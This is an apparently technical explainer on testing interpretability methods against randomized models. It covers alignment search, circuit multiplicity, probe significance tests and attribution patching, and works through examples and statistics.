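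Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a perfect map exists for any algorithm that solves a task. The main conditions are that different prompts produce different activation vectors, that every answer is reachable from some activation vector, and that the network solves the task. They also prove that a random transformer almost certainly meets the first condition, at least with exact arithmetic, so its activations preserve the information in the prompt.

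The theorem doesn't cover random models, because they don't solve the task, but the experiments succeeded anyway. A likely reason is that IIA scores the model only after a swap. The map and its inverse cancel when nothing is swapped, so the model's ordinary answers don't improve. During a swap, the map can move the vector wherever it is needed, so a model that guesses on ordinary prompts can still have a perfect IIA.

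Activation patching lacks this freedom because it replaces a component's whole activation with $h_s$. Attribution patching estimates the effect of that replacement, and neither method trains a map.

### A rotation search on a random BERT

*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a replication by a single researcher, tested rotations on BERT, which has a 768-dimensional residual stream. The researcher fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "She has a dog" implies "She has an animal", but under negation the implication reverses, so "She doesn't have an animal" implies "She doesn't have a dog". The proposed algorithm has two variables, one for negation and one for the relation between the two nouns. The researcher searched for both at layer 9, in the vector BERT uses for classification.

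The trained model's best IIA over three seeds was 0.952. With all of BERT's weights random, IIA was 0.360 when the search swapped 64 dimensions, 0.385 with 128 and 0.393 with 256. The researcher also applied cascading randomization from the output down.

| Randomized so far | Task F1 | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
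| Down to layer 10 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Down to layer 9 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Down to layer 8 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Down to layer 7 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Everything, including embeddings | 0.333 | 0.339 |

The alignment depends on the trained weights, and the rotation search passes the test that the flexible maps fail. But the replication treats 0.50 as chance and scores below it as especially reassuring, which is probably a misreading. A model that gives the same answer to every example gets an F1 of 0.667 for the class it always predicts and 0 for the other, which averages to 0.333 if the classes are equally common. This is exactly the task score of the randomized models. Their IIA is close to the same value, so it probably uses the same kind of average. If so, the random BERT gave the same answer after nearly every swap.

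The row for layer 11 is harder to explain. The model's task F1 is already 0.333, which suggests that it gives the same answer to every ordinary example, but its IIA is 0.682. Swaps can evidently still push the activation far enough to change the answer, and with the trained rotation the change often fits the algorithm. The layers up to layer 10 are still trained here, so they provide real information about negation. The model can no longer use that information as the intact model did, but the rotation partly makes up for this.

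The search on the random BERT was also rather short, at about 1,875 training steps (24,000 examples in batches of 64, for five epochs). When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to a random Pythia-31M, the loss stayed flat until about step 6,000 and then suddenly fell. Stopping a search too early can therefore make a method look safer than it is. But they found no near-perfect alignment in the random Pythia-410M even after training their rotations for about 7,800 steps, so the short search is probably not the main reason the method passed on BERT.

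Rotations also have this problem. According to the replication, IIA rose to 0.64 in Geiger and colleagues' own test on a random feedforward network when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input. Wider layers contain more directions to choose from.

In the replication, the researcher also kept the trained BERT and randomized the search target. IIA was 0.507 with shuffled answers and 0.503 with two random variables in place of negation and word relation. These scores mean little if the researcher measured them on new examples, because nobody can predict random answers for new examples. The training loss is more informative. It ended at 77 for the correct algorithm but at 680 and 2,373 for the random targets, so the rotation was apparently not flexible enough to memorize them.

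### Many circuits in one small network

A circuit search that fits no parameters can still find many circuits that perform a task perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs on logic gates and kept them small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried removing every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly.

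For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as simpler gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations. They found 536 such readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also tried the opposite approach, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for its variables. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to place the variables with a perfect IIA.

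As the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and every network had more than one. Training on several gates at once reduced the number, possibly because the network then had fewer spare neurons.

In a somewhat more realistic test, Méloux and colleagues trained an MLP to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, considered as a separate network, had 3,209 valid circuits.

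There is little evidence on random networks. Méloux and colleagues report in one sentence, without counts, that they also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Because these networks compute the gate, a circuit for it isn't a false positive. The finding shows that several incompatible explanations can fit an untrained network, but not that circuit searches find a behavior in a network that lacks it.

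The 85 circuits also matter for attribution in trained models. If each reproduces the behavior perfectly, we can't tell from faithfulness alone which one a ranking of components should recover. Two attribution methods could produce different circuits without either being wrong.

### Masks and embeddings that make random transformers work

A search with enough freedom can produce a behavior that the random model doesn't have. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) kept a transformer's internal layers random and trained only its input embeddings and unembedding. The resulting models could add, recall associations and check whether parentheses were balanced.

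In *What's Hidden in a One-Layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen and colleagues (2021) trained only masks, which set some weights to zero and leave the rest at their random values. By applying different masks to the random weights of a single layer, they built a network that could translate text.

In both cases, training produced the new behavior, even though the layers or weights were random. The same can happen in a circuit search that learns which parts of a model to keep. Pythia-160M's 156 heads and MLP blocks can form about $10^{47}$ subsets, and a mask over individual weights has far more possibilities.

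Suppose a researcher tests subsets on 20 prompts with two possible answers each. A subset that answers at random has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of getting all 20 right. If the researcher tries ten million such subsets and their answers are independent, about ten will be perfect. These ten would be right only half the time on new prompts, so the researcher needs a separate test set.

The result also depends on the search's objective. A mask trained to give correct answers can create a behavior in a random model, but one trained to match the full model's output can only reproduce the random model's noise, so even a perfect match wouldn't look like a solution to the task.

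Attribution patching fits no parameters, so its scores in a random model can accurately describe small and meaningless effects. A circuit built from those scores could still be a spurious explanation of the model.

The metric contains the right answer, so keeping the components with positive contributions amounts to a search. Take a random model with 144 heads whose contributions to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" are independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If they simply add up, the full model's lead has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. But the heads with positive contributions give "Paris" an average lead of

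$$144\times 0.1\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 5.7$$

This circuit gives the right answer a large lead, although the model has learned nothing about Paris. Averaging over 100 unrelated prompts would reduce the lead to about 0.57, if each head's contributions are independent between prompts. The lead would vanish on new prompts of the same kind. If all the prompts are variations on one sentence, the contributions will probably be similar each time and the lead will persist. Researchers who run attribution patching on a random model should therefore test the scores and the resulting circuit separately.

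### Random circuits and random weights as comparisons

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) develops statistical tests that compare a proposed circuit with circuits drawn at random from the same trained model. Rerunning the whole search on models with random weights is a different test, and a circuit can pass one and fail the other.

| | Random circuits, same trained weights | Same search, random weights |
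|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Whether the circuit is better than other parts of the model | Whether the search finds equally good circuits in models that learned nothing |
| A mask search flexible enough to succeed on any network | Passes | Fails |
| A search that picks circuits at random, in a model where most circuits work | Fails | Passes |

The circuit found by the mask search passes the comparison with random circuits because it was optimized and they weren't. The same would be true in a random model, so the comparison can't show that the mask created the behavior.

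The network in the last row has so many redundant parts that nearly any circuit in it performs well. Circuits in models with random weights perform badly, so even a randomly chosen circuit from this network passes the comparison with random weights. To show that a chosen circuit is no better than chance, testers need to compare it with random circuits from the same network.

Random circuits also take much less compute to test, since they require only extra runs of one model. Comparing with random weights means repeating the entire search for each random model, including any training of masks or maps. If a mask took an hour to train, repeating the training on 20 random models would take another 20 hours.

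### Probes on random models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the large number of areas tested.

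The test needs a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. The tester computes T for the trained model, then runs the same method on B randomized models and computes T for each. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where the count is the number of random models whose score is at least as high as the trained model's. Suppose a probe is 62% accurate on the trained model, and three of 20 random models reach 62% or more. Then p is 4/21, or 0.19, and the probe's accuracy is no evidence of learning.

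The test is valid for any number of random models, B, because if the trained model were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. But a small B limits how low p can go. With 20 random models, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100, it is 1/101, or 0.0099.

Testing several layers requires more random models. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 12 layers each p-value must be at most 0.05/12, or 1/240, which takes at least 239 random models. For 144 attention heads, it takes at least 2,879. A tester can avoid this by comparing only the highest head score from each model. Then 20 random models are enough again.

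*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to linear probes in three experiments, each with 100 random models.

| What the probe predicts | Trained model | What was random in the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | The whole model | No layer differs significantly from the random models |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | The whole model | Only the middle layers do significantly better |
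| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m | The transformer layers, but not the embeddings | The final layers do significantly better |

In the sentiment experiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. A researcher who made only that comparison would have concluded that every layer represents sentiment. The trained model's advantage over the random models grew in later layers, so the lack of significance doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

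Random models do well here because the words themselves give so much away. The probe received the average of a review's token vectors. If each word has a fixed random vector $e_t$ and makes up a share $q_t$ of the review, a linear probe with weights w computes

$$w\cdot\sum_t q_t\,e_t=\sum_t q_t\,(w\cdot e_t)$$

The probe can therefore give "terrible" a negative weight and "wonderful" a positive one, even though their vectors are random. Random layers change these vectors, but the residual stream still carries much of the original signal. SAEs trained on random models find many single-token features, probably for the same reason.

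The Pythia experiment kept the trained embeddings, so it tests only what the later layers add. The embeddings already explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% after the random layers. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

A difference of many standard deviations can be a small improvement, because the standard deviation measures how much the random models differ from each other. If their explained variance typically differs by only 0.2 percentage points, an improvement of 5 points is 25 standard deviations. The p-value would be 0.0099 however large the improvement, because the trained model can't do better than beat all 100 random ones.

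The paper suggests other ways to randomize, including resetting a single block, using a partly trained checkpoint and rotating the activations at random. A random rotation can't test an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same accuracy. The rotation would be useful for testing a claim about single neurons, since it mixes all the neurons in a layer.

### Applying the test to gradient attribution

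*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes using the correlation between scores and measured intervention effects as T for attribution methods, but its experiments cover only probes. For attribution patching, a tester would compute the scores of all heads, patch each head exactly to measure its effect, and correlate the scores with the effects. Repeating this on 20 random models gives the p-value. In a model with 144 heads, patching each head on 50 pairs of prompts takes 7,200 runs, or about 151,000 runs for all 21 models.

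This version of the test could easily mislead, because attribution patching may be more accurate on random models than on trained ones. Random heads rarely have the saturated attention that causes many of its errors. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 in the trained model and 0.9 in every random one. Then p is 21/21, or 1, even though the scores predicted the patching effects fairly well in every model. Unlike a probe, which ought to fail on a random model, an accurate attribution method ought to work on one, so its accuracy there should not count against it.

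A better version keeps the patching effects of the trained model and randomizes only the scores. Let s(θ) be the attribution scores and e(θ) the measured effects in a model with weights θ. The tester compares

$$T_{\text{obs}}=\rho\big(s(\theta),\,e(\theta)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad T_b=\rho\big(s(\theta_b),\,e(\theta)\big)$$

where ρ is the rank correlation and $\theta_b$ are the weights of random model b. A low p-value now means that the trained model's scores predict its own patching effects better than a random model's scores do. This is also cheaper, because only the trained model needs exact patching, so it takes 7,200 patching runs in total.

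This test is easy to pass if $\theta_b$ is fully random, because the random scores can then predict the effects only through differences between layers. Scoring each head by the size of its activation change might also pass. A harder test randomizes only the unembedding and the layers above each head. The absolute random scores then already reflect activation size, so attribution patching can predict the absolute effects better than those scores do only if the trained gradient adds something useful.

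### Beating a random network is a low bar

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that comparison with a random network is a weak test. If an explanation fits a trained model significantly better than explanations fit models with fully random weights, chance and architecture are unlikely to account for the result. But many wrong explanations would also pass, since they only have to beat explanations of random models. The paper regards this as the deeper problem, because trained networks often contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the same behavior.

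Attribution patching can miss such mechanisms even when its scores agree perfectly with exact patching. Suppose two heads have activations a and b, and the output is

$$m=\min(1,\;a+b)$$

with a = b = 1 on the clean prompt. Setting either head to zero leaves the output at 1, so exact patching gives both an effect of zero. The gradient is zero too, so attribution patching agrees. But setting both heads to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. A test that uses single-head patching as its standard would count these two scores as correct, however many random models it includes.

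Patching the two heads together would reveal the error, but a model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs, and groups of three heads may also back each other up. The paper recommends more targeted interventions for this problem. For example, a tester could patch only pairs of heads that write to similar directions in the residual stream, because these are the most likely to replace each other. Backup heads seem to occur in trained transformers, including the sorting models that Ye studied.
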